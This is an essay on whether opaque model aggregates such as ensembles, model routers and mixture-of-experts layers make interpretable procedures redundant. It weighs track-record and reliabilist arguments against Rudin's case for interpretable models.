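# Does an Opaque Aggregate of Models Make Interpretable Procedures Redundant?

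## Aggregates, members and interpretable procedures

An aggregate is an AI system that computes its output from the outputs of several models or sub-networks, called its members. Engineers build aggregates because a combination often makes fewer errors than its members make alone, and most leading language models now have this structure inside a single network. Combining models usually makes the system opaque, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot easily follow what happens in between. An interpretable procedure is a rule or model whose steps a person can follow and check from input to output. If an opaque aggregate performs well, do people still need the interpretable procedure, or need to know which of the aggregate's internal procedures account for its answers?

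Forecasting is a simple example. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked fifteen language models to estimate the probability of statements from a prediction market, then merged the fifteen estimates for each statement into one. A user can judge the accuracy of the merged forecasts by comparing earlier ones with the outcomes. But if the merged estimate is 0.73, she cannot tell from it whether the models roughly agreed or two outliers shifted the result, and she does not know how any model reached its estimate. Whether this should matter to her depends partly on how the system combines its members' estimates.

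### Four ways of combining members

The simplest method treats every member alike. It takes the plain average of probabilities, or a majority vote over labels or short answers, which *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025) defines as choosing the most common output. The classic example is Breiman's random forest (2001), which grows 50 or 100 decision trees on the same data, with some randomness in how each one grows, and picks the class with the most votes. The designer still has to choose between rules such as the mean and the median, and that choice affects how far one outlier can move the result. Forecasts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.47 and a median of 0.3.

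A designer can also fit the weights to past questions with known outcomes. Logistic regression multiplies each member's forecast by that member's weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A weight can be negative, in which case a higher forecast from that member lowers the merged forecast. Douven also trained a small neural network to merge the forecasts. Such a network has no single weight per member, because the effect of one member's forecast depends on the other fourteen forecasts.

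A model router is a separate system that chooses which whole model answers a query, without blending models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the product at its August 2025 launch as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model.

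The remaining kind of aggregate sits inside a single neural network. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many of those layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. The name promises more than it should: an expert is simply one of the parallel sub-networks, whatever it has learned to do. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the layer's output as

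y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the layer's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight on that output. Most of the weights are zero. A small component, the expert router, gives every expert a score for the token, keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others. Engineers call this top-k selection. In an example from ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, a layer has sixteen experts and each token goes to the top two. The router chooses afresh for each token at each such layer, so the same word can take different paths in different sentences.

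The router first turns its scores into probabilities over all the experts, and models then use one of two conventions to set the weights. Suppose the top two experts receive probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20. Some models use these numbers directly, so the weights sum to 0.5. Others rescale them to sum to one, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The choice of convention matters a great deal when somebody removes an expert.

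Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a handful of experts that did well early in training. Developers counter this with load balancing, a training pressure that spreads tokens more evenly. The models used in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) include Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 256 experts in each of 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. Each token therefore requires 384 expert computations, and in every layer the router picks one of about 410 trillion possible groups of eight.

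The MoE formula also covers several of the other ways to combine models. In a plain average, each weight gᵢ is 1 divided by the number of members. Logistic regression uses unequal weights that stay the same for every input, followed by the squeezing step. A model router uses the query to choose which weight to set to 1, and sets the others to 0. In an MoE layer, the weights and the set of experts with nonzero weight change with every token. The median and the neural combiner do not fit the formula.

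### Knowing the rule and knowing the members

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three meanings of "interpretable". In the first, a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculation in reasonable time. In the second, each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, such as a branch in a decision tree that reads "blood pressure over 150". In the third, people understand the training algorithm well enough to prove that it settles on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this division, under the names simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Lipton also warns that a model's type doesn't guarantee that it is interpretable, because a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

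Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that any single definition of interpretability can serve every field. She usually calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects knowledge of the domain. A designer might require, for example, that predicted risk never falls as some measurement rises. For tabular data she often favours sparse models, which have few terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

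Understanding an aggregate requires knowing both how it combines its members' outputs and what the members do. The combination rule can be simple even when the members are opaque. Anyone can average fifteen forecasts by hand without knowing why one of the models gave 0.9. In Breiman's random forests, each tree is readable, but the number of trees makes the forest hard to interpret. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F, because a person can't realistically work out what produced a plurality vote among 100 trees.

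An aggregate can be hard to interpret even when a person can read every member and knows the rule that combines them. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that this can happen even in very small systems. One kind of explanation they study is the "sufficient reason", a set of inputs that fixes the output whatever values the other inputs take. For a single linear model or a single decision tree, a computer can quickly check whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason. This is also true for a combination of a few decision trees. For a combination of just two linear models, however, no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. These are worst-case results, so a particular pair of linear models may still be easy to explain.

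When the members are neural networks, each one is also hard to interpret internally. A network can store more concepts than it has units, so one unit may serve several unrelated concepts, whereas an inspector would like each unit to stand for just one. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) sets out the geometry of this phenomenon, called superposition. In a network with two units, their joint activity is a point on a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. The network can still hold three concepts if it assigns them directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the other two show a false reading of −0.5, which the network can remove by setting negative values to zero. When two concepts are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works as long as concepts rarely coincide,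 but it makes the network harder to inspect because the same unit is active for unrelated reasons.

The standard tool against superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept. Every layer needs its own SAE, and Herbst and colleagues count the amount of computation required among the method's drawbacks.

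### Three measures of dominance

Dominance means that a few members account for most of an aggregate's output. A claim of dominance has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure the members' contributions, and the available measures can give conflicting results for the same system.

Weight is the easiest to read off. For one token it is gᵢ. Over many tokens, the share of the router's total weight that goes to given experts is called their routing mass. Herbst and colleagues explain that weight alone misleads because a selected expert's output may still be close to zero. They therefore measure the size of the contribution, the weight times the length of the output vector, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, use the same product to decide which experts a model can do without, and average it only over the tokens for which an expert is active.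 An expert that the router rarely picks, but that has a large effect when picked, then keeps a high score.

The third measure is what changes when a member is removed. It comes closest to what people mean when they ask whether a member matters, but it is also the hardest to define. Suppose three members have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their outputs, treated here as plain numbers, are 1, 5 and 2. The aggregate's output is 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.3.

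| Member | Weight | Output size | Contribution | Aggregate after removal, other weights unchanged | Aggregate after removal, other weights rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.14 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.33 |

A has the largest weight, but B contributes the most to the output, about 65 percent of the total. Removing B changes the output most if the other weights stay fixed. If they are rescaled, removing A changes it more than removing B does, because most of A's weight passes to B, whose output is large.

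The same ambiguity exists in real models, on a much larger scale. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) switched off half the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an MoE model with 64 experts per layer, and measured perplexity, which rises as a language model gets worse at predicting text. The intact model scored 9.00. With the same experts switched off, it scored 17.21 when the remaining weights were left unchanged and 258,621.64 when they were rescaled to sum to one. The model was trained with weights that sum to less than one, so rescaling amplified the experts' output far beyond the range the rest of the network was trained on. Qwen3-30B was trained with rescaled weights, and it scored better with rescaling (11.54) than with the router's raw probabilities (111.84). A score for a model "without" certain experts is therefore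 hard to interpret unless we know how they were removed.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose B is removed and the router replaces it with a fourth member whose output is 4.8, at the same weight of 0.3. The aggregate moves only from 2.3 to 2.24, even though B made the largest contribution. Breiman found the same effect with input variables in data on 155 hepatitis patients. His forest identified two of the nineteen variables as important. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3 percent, the two together did no better, and deleting either one from a logistic regression changed little. The two were highly correlated, and each could substitute for the other.

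Experts overlap as well, though less completely. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, used the experts' outputs to estimate how many distinct experts two MoE models effectively have. The estimate was at most 65 percent of the nominal number in every layer. This overlap probably helps explain why Lasby and colleagues could delete half the experts from two very large models and lose no more than 2 percent in accuracy on code generation. They also chose the experts that contributed least, so deleting a different half might reduce accuracy more. Tseng and colleagues found that some pairs of experts work together far more often than chance would predict, and that scoring each expert separately misses the extra damage from losing both.

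### Three senses of "redundant"

An interpretable procedure is redundant for accuracy if the aggregate predicts at least as well without it. This can be measured, and the difference is sometimes large. On one of Breiman's tests, recognising printed letters, a single tree misclassified 12.4 percent of cases and the forest 3.4 percent.

Interpretable procedures are redundant for justified reliance if the user has good reason to act on the aggregate's output without following how the system produced it. Lipton observes that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, users can trust a sufficiently accurate model and interpretability serves no purpose. But he notes that people also use "trust" in a more demanding sense. Before they hand over control, they may want to know which cases a model gets wrong and whether a human would have got those cases right.

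In the last sense, a procedure is redundant only if people can find what went wrong, and who or what is responsible, without its help. When developers complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 performed worse than they expected, many blamed the router, according to Fortune. A bad answer from such a system may come from a weak model or from a router that chose the wrong one, and each needs a different repair. Breiman, though enthusiastic about forests, gives an example of how a readable model can help locate a fault. He once showed Colorado judges a decision tree for delays in criminal trials, in which one branch singled out District N as slow. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." A forest might have predicted the delays better, but it would have had no single branch that showed the judges which district was slow.

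A procedure can thus be redundant in one sense and indispensable in another, and much of the disagreement over opaque aggregates is about which sense should count. Breiman's advice to pursue predictive accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards leads to the view that a well-tested record is enough. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can follow from the start, because an explanation added later to a black box cannot match the model's behavior everywhere. Herbst and colleagues make possible a position between these two, that people can interpret an aggregate through its parts if they examine whole experts rather than single units.

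## The view that a tested record is enough

On this view, people may rely on an opaque aggregate once it has performed well on enough cases like the ones they care about. They don't need to know what its members do or which of them dominate. The first argument for this view is that some of the best-known mathematical results about combining judgments hold even when nobody understands the members.

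### How errors cancel

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same probability of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Take fifteen voters who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is correct whenever at least eight of them are, which happens with probability

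P = Σ C(15, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(15−j), summed from j = 8 to 15, ≈ 0.95

where C(15, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of fifteen. A single voter is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, and the majority in about five.

This calculation depends on how accurate the voters are, not on how they reach their answers. If each were right only 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 21 percent of the time, so voting would be less accurate than relying on a single voter. The calculation also assumes that the voters make mistakes independently, which may not be true of models trained on similar data.

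Averages of forecasts have a weaker guarantee that holds even when the forecasts are not independent. If the event happens in the earlier example, the forecasts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 have squared errors of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.38. The merged forecast of 0.47 has a squared error of about 0.28. The improvement of roughly 0.10 equals the average squared distance of the three forecasts from their mean, and simple algebra shows that the two are always equal. An average therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, even in a single case. But it can easily do worse than its best member, and here it does much worse than the forecast of 0.9.

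### A guarantee against the best member

Usually nobody knows in advance which member will perform best. The Hedge algorithm therefore shifts weight towards the members that have performed better so far.

1. Give each of the N members a weight of 1.
2. In each round, divide every weight by the total, so that the resulting shares pᵢ sum to 1. Follow member i with probability pᵢ, or split the stake among the members in these proportions.
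3. Observe every member's loss ℓᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The aggregate's own expected loss for the round is Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ.
4. Multiply each member's weight by e^(−ηℓᵢ), where η is a fixed positive number that controls how fast the weights react. Then begin the next round.

With three members, η = 0.5 and first-round losses of 0, 1 and 0.5, the weights become 1, 0.61 and 0.78. The member that made no error now has 42 percent of the total weight, and the worst member has 25 percent. A member keeps some weight after a mistake, but its share shrinks exponentially as its mistakes accumulate.

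With a suitable η, Hedge's total expected loss after T rounds exceeds that of the best single member by at most √((T ln N)/2). For 100 members and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 152 units, or 0.015 a round. Adding members raises the bound slowly, because it depends on N only through ln N. With 10,000 members instead of 100, it rises to about 215.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. At the end this sum is at least as large as the best member's weight alone, e^(−ηL), where L is that member's total loss. There is also an upper limit. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that if Hedge loses h in a round, the sum of the weights after that round is at most e^(−ηh + η²/8) times what it was before. Write H for Hedge's total loss over all T rounds. The two limits together give

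e^(−ηL) ≤ N e^(−ηH + η²T/8)

and taking logarithms and rearranging gives

H ≤ L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the last two terms equal, and their sum is the bound.

These steps don't depend on what the members are. They could be neural networks, decision trees or coin tosses, and they could all fail on the same cases. The losses could even come from an opponent trying to make the algorithm fail. Hedge requires only that losses stay within a known range and become visible after each round, whereas Condorcet's theorem requires independent voters. The guarantee also doesn't depend on anyone inspecting the final weights, though a user can do so to see which members dominate.

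However, the bound limits only the total, not the loss in any one round. It would allow 9,849 rounds in which the aggregate matches the best member and 151 in which it loses a full unit while the best member loses nothing. If each round is a patient, a good average does little for those 151 people. The guarantee is also relative to the best member, so if that member loses 0.4 a round on average, Hedge may lose 0.415.

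Some kinds of aggregate also can't use Hedge, because it requires the loss of every member in every round, including those it gives little weight. Sending a query to one model, as a model router does, doesn't show how the others would have answered unless someone runs them all. Versions of the algorithm exist for that situation, but their guarantees are much weaker when there are many members.

### Rewards that a user can predict

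A user may want to know how well the aggregate will do, which she can't learn by comparing it with its best member. Globus Harris, Gupta and colleagues, in *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, show how to build ensembles whose average reward a user can predict. They consider decisions that depend on several unknown quantities, such as the returns on a set of assets. Each model predicts these quantities and recommends the action that is best according to its predictions, within some constraint such as a budget. The predictions also imply a reward for that action, which they call the model's self-assessed payoff.

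Combining the models by following whichever one predicts the highest value favors overestimates. Suppose two models recommend actions that are each worth 10 on average, and each model independently predicts 8 or 12 with equal probability. The higher of the two predictions is 12 three times out of four, so the ensemble's predictions average 11, while the actions it chooses are worth 10 on average. This bias comes entirely from choosing between the models, since each is unbiased by itself.

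The first method corrects the models for this selection. It groups cases by which model predicts the highest payoff and which action that model recommends, then looks for groups in which that model's predictions are too high or too low on average. It shifts the model's predictions for such a group by the average error. A shift can change which model predicts the highest payoff, so the method checks again and repeats. The process must end because every correction reduces a model's squared error by at least a fixed amount. When it stops, the ensemble's average actual payoff matches, up to a small error that the designer controls, the average of the highest corrected prediction in each case. This can be well above the best single model's average payoff.

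This method needs the members' numerical predictions, but no account of how the members made them. A second method needs only the actions that the members recommend. It trains one new predictor and corrects it in the same way for each member's recommendations and for the predictor's own. The resulting decisions do at least as well on average as any member's, again up to a small error.

Globus Harris and colleagues call these decisions transparent, in the sense that a user can reliably predict the long-run reward even when individual predictions are wrong. This transparency covers only performance, so a user could have it in full and still not know which member drove a given decision, or why. The guarantee also depends on deployment data having the same distribution as the training data. Hedge doesn't need that assumption, but it guarantees only that the aggregate will keep up with its best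 member, which doesn't tell the user how much reward to expect.

### What testing can justify

Guarantees of this kind concern averages, and somebody still has to decide whether good average behavior is a reason to trust the system. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that behavior is the only thing to ask about. An AI system, on this account, is a tool that turns inputs into outputs. It has no good or bad intentions, so trusting it means expecting it to do a particular job. The user should first state that job as a "trust contract", which specifies the kind of data the system will face, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. Trustworthiness is then a conditional probability:

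P(the system fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behavior).

Shen calls each piece of evidence a "behavior certificate", which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the system does. For the fifteen merged language models, the observation might be a good score on 500 old political questions not used to fit the weights. The conclusion would be that the merged forecasts will score about as well on similar questions. Shen proposes grading certificates from 1 to 5 on whether the conclusion follows from the observation, whether it bears on the contract and whether people can understand it. A mathematical proof may get a 5 for correctness but only a 1 or 2 for relevance. A doctor who needs the right answer for one patient would probably give Hedge's bound similar grades.

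Shen then asks how much access a person needs to judge a model. At the lowest level, she doesn't know the model exists. At the next, she knows of it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, she can run it on anything she likes but can't see inside, and at level 3, she can also see how it works. Shen concludes that level 2 is enough. If trust concerns only behavior, a person who can test the model on any data and any task can collect all the evidence she needs, so interpretability is not necessary.

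Shen also argues that inspection is not sufficient for trust, except for simple models with simple jobs. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about code he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Some programs' behavior can't be predicted by inspection at all. Shen compares trust based on inspection alone to approving a drug because the theory behind it sounds right.

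The first half of this argument is true almost by definition, and it won't persuade anyone who uses "trust" in Lipton's more demanding sense. The argument also requires that users be able to run the model at will, which puts them in a much stronger position than reading the developer's published scores. Most users of a commercial aggregate can't do this. Shen admits that the testing can take enormous effort. A system that keeps adjusting its weights, as Hedge does, may also need new certificates after the weights change.

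Shen thinks interpretability is most useful for revealing faults that would otherwise take a lot of data to find. In one example, an analysis of an image classifier showed that it relied on spoons to recognize chocolate sauce, because the two often appeared together in its training pictures. That is enough to predict that the classifier will fail on sauce without a spoon. Shen considers evidence that a model reasons correctly much weaker, because the model can still fail for some other reason.

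Doctors rely on many treatments they can't explain. They gave aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without a settled account of why it stabilizes mood. Treatments based on convincing theories have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

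The argument is that a doctor who may prescribe a drug because it passed good trials may also use a diagnostic system that passed equally good ones. Rejecting a more accurate system because it is opaque means that some patients will get the wrong diagnosis. This seems right as far as it goes, but drugs are held to a high standard. Regulators approve them for particular uses, after trials against existing treatments, and can withdraw them later. A high score on a collection of old scans does not meet that standard. It also matters whether a doctor decides how to use the system's output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

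### Reliability from the outside

In philosophy, the idea that a good track record can justify belief is called reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even when the believer can't say how the process works. Its best-known defender, Alvin Goldman, illustrated this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today and you keep the machine, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but you have no such reason for confidence if an unreliable machine made today's cup by luck.

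Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which take far more steps than a person could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe almost no results from large simulations. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may believe a result when the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike Goldman, they expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable.

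They name four sources for those reasons. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can also check whether differently built models agree, look at the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and draw on expert judgment. Expert judgment is fairly weak by itself, while verification and validation are stronger. A good history is only one part of what makes a simulation reliable.

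Agreement between models is the source most like an ensemble, and it can involve a lot of outside knowledge. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that tracked individual people and one that moved groups of people between regions. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is some reason to believe the date. Their estimates of how many people would fall ill differed by 5 to 10 percent, and the researchers attributed the gap to the second model's assumption that people within a group mix evenly. They could do this because they knew how both models worked. When two opaque members of an ensemble agree, it is harder to tell whether they reached the answer separately or share an assumption.

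Reliabilists also give less weight to a single accuracy figure than their critics might expect. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was about 95 percent accurate. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result was not simply overfitting. Durán still does not consider the network reliable, because the labels reflected only whether somebody had a conviction or was wanted by the police, and the system used no concept of criminality. He points out that high accuracy can also result from the choice of data and settings.

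This verdict is sensible, but it makes reliabilism a less simple alternative to interpretability than it first appears. Durán looks at how a system was built, which concepts its makers used and whether other scientists have tested its claims. Someone can assess these things without following the network's calculations, but they need to know much more about the system than its past scores.

### A record in forecasting

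Forecasting is a good test of this view because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, even if no one understands the forecaster. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers enter AI bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, its hand-picked professional forecasters answer a subset of the questions each season to provide a human baseline.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93 times in 100. The result gives no reason to think the professionals were better, though it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The bots have caught up quickly, after trailing by 20.03 points in the second quarter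 of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provides similar evidence from a different benchmark, where the human forecasters have exceptional records.

Metaculus also scored a team of all 274 bots, which finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. The larger team did much worse than the best ten, contrary to what a careless reading of Condorcet might suggest. A record of results was enough to decide which bots to include. This supports the view rather well, but if the ranking used the same season's questions, some of the top team's success was luck that a user choosing in advance could not count on.

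The bots' users therefore lose little accuracy by not knowing how the team works. The bots did less well individually, and Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every one of them. The comparison also doesn't test an opaque aggregate against an interpretable procedure, because professional forecasters don't follow a rule that others can check step by step. People can, however, question forecasters about their reasons, which isn't possible with a merged number.

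### When nobody knows why it works

A record can show that a system works without showing why, so it gives little help when the system stops working. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a version of this complaint from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl wrote that deep learning gives the right results most of the time, but when it doesn't, "you don't have ...". The cause could be the program, the method, or a change in the world.

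Defenders reply that an explanation may be no better than a guess. Shen argues that adding one to a black box afterwards creates a second worry, because the explanation may misdescribe the model. Shen also sees a risk in Rudin's alternative of readable models. In one set of experiments, people trusted transparent models too much, even ones that performed worse than a black box, and were less able to correct the models' mistakes. Older research on automation found that people who knew why a system had erred trusted it more, even when it didn't deserve that trust.

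These findings are a problem for the view that readable models automatically make users more careful. They are a weaker objection to Pearl, because even if some explanations mislead, an engineer looking for a fault in an opaque aggregate still has no explanation to work from.

Shen replies that a bug is unwanted behavior, so testing can reveal it, and developers can often remove it by retraining the model on better data without finding the part responsible. Durán suggests a way to begin diagnosing a serious error without looking inside the system, which is to run it again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic, and people should then ask which of their reasons for thinking the system reliable was wrong or missing.

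He gives the example of NarxCare, a system that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. People could understand that mistake without examining a neural network, but they had to know that the system counted prescriptions by name, which is a fact about its procedure and not its record.

The same paper describes a failure in which the details mattered even more, that of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came partly from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, but the new rocket flew differently. Investigators found that the software had tried to store a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity in a 16-bit space that was too small for it. The earlier flights had given good reason to trust the software, but they did not help anyone find that line of code.

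## The view that interpretable procedures are still needed

The Ariane investigators found the fault because they could read the program. Rudin wants people to be able to read the models that help decide who gets parole, a loan or a treatment. She argues that an explanation added to a black box afterwards can misdescribe it, and that for many problems a simple model predicts about as well. If both claims hold, people who make high-stakes decisions should use the simple model, since they would lose almost no accuracy. The argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy, because if simple models were much less accurate, a hospital would have to weigh misleading explanations against missed diagnoses.

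### Explanations that don't match the model

The explanations Rudin criticizes usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. The simpler model must differ from the black box somewhere, because otherwise people could use it instead. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10 percent. A user can find those cases by running both models, but she can't tell from the outputs when the simpler model reaches the same answer in a different way.

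Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model can use race to reproduce scores computed without it. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, but outsiders can't check because the company keeps the formula secret.

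An explanation can also be accurate but give too little information. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that affect an image classifier's output. Rudin shows saliency maps of the same dog photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

COMPAS is an awkward example of an opaque aggregate because its opacity comes from secrecy, not complexity. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. Her point about imitation still applies to ensembles, because two models with the same outputs can work in different ways.

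### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The CORELS algorithm found these rules by minimizing the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

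Rudin's explanation for such results is the Rashomon set, which takes its name from Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give different accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as the set of models whose training loss is below a chosen threshold. If L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the best model in a class F, and θ is the tolerance, the set is

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

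The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in F that belong to R.

To see why noise matters, suppose three yes-or-no facts divide people into eight equally common groups. A model makes one prediction per group, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. Suppose the best one predicts an arrest for everyone with a prior offense, except in one group. If the outcomes contain no noise, this model is always right, and changing its prediction for a single group lowers its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, the Rashomon set therefore contains only the best model.

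If only 60 percent of people in each group have the more common outcome, the best model is right 60 percent of the time, but changing its prediction for one group lowers accuracy by just 2.5 percentage points. The set now holds 37 models, 14 percent of the total, including the simple rule that ignores the exception.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that analysts' habits strengthen this effect. Noise makes models do worse on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) adds a geometric argument. If the Rashomon set contains a complicated curve and all the curves close to it, some of those nearby curves are probably smoother and simpler.

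*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. In all 52 datasets it examines, as the class of models grows more complex, the Rashomon ratio falls only after accuracy has risen and leveled off. Analysts can rarely count the models in the set directly, so a rule of thumb is to train several very different algorithms, such as a random forest, a neural network and a logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

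The inference fails when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives this as an easy way to construct a tiny Rashomon set. Images come close to this case, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks. The inference also fails if the simpler class can't approximate the complicated one. Even where a good simple model exists, finding it is computationally hard in general, although CORELS needed less than a minute for the Florida data.

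A large Rashomon set is also a problem for Rudin's position, because its models can make different predictions about the same person. In the example above, the simple rule predicts an arrest for people in the exceptional group and the best model doesn't. A man in that group can read the rule that counted against him, but he may fairly ask why the court chose it over 36 others. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them.

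### How large the gap is

In Breiman's test on printed letters, the forest made far fewer errors than a single tree. This result is compatible with Rudin's theory, which allows a large gap in accuracy when each item has a definite identity, as a printed letter does. Rudin also objects that Breiman judged all decision trees by CART, a 1984 method that chooses one split at a time and never searches for the best whole tree. Newer algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes.

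More recently, Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared compact models with boosted ensembles, which add small trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The comparison covered 40 tabular datasets and used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A new method that caps the number of patterns in a logistic regression came within 1.4 points of the tuned ensembles on average, with 14 to 28 times fewer components. RuleFit, which takes if-then rules from a tree ensemble and weights them, did about as well as the new method.

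The explainable boosting machine (EBM) had a small but statistically significant advantage over the new method. An EBM adds up one curve per variable, plus tables for selected pairs of variables. It is a kind of ensemble, because training builds these curves from many small trees. Each tree uses only one variable or one pair, so the trees add up to curves and tables that a person can plot. The drawback is a much larger set of tables to inspect.

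Sixteen of the 40 datasets were synthetic tests of interactions between variables, the problem that Krishnamoorthy designed the new method to solve, so the average may flatter it. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two independent markers is high, and each is high in half of all patients. Neither marker alone gives a doctor any information, but together they settle the diagnosis. A method that screens variables one at a time discards both. Krishnamoorthy therefore scores each pair by

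I(f₁, f₂; y) − I(f₁; y) − I(f₂; y)

where I measures how much the markers f₁ and f₂ reveal about the outcome y. Here the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, so the pair stays in. The method did worse when the outcome depended on three or more variables at once.

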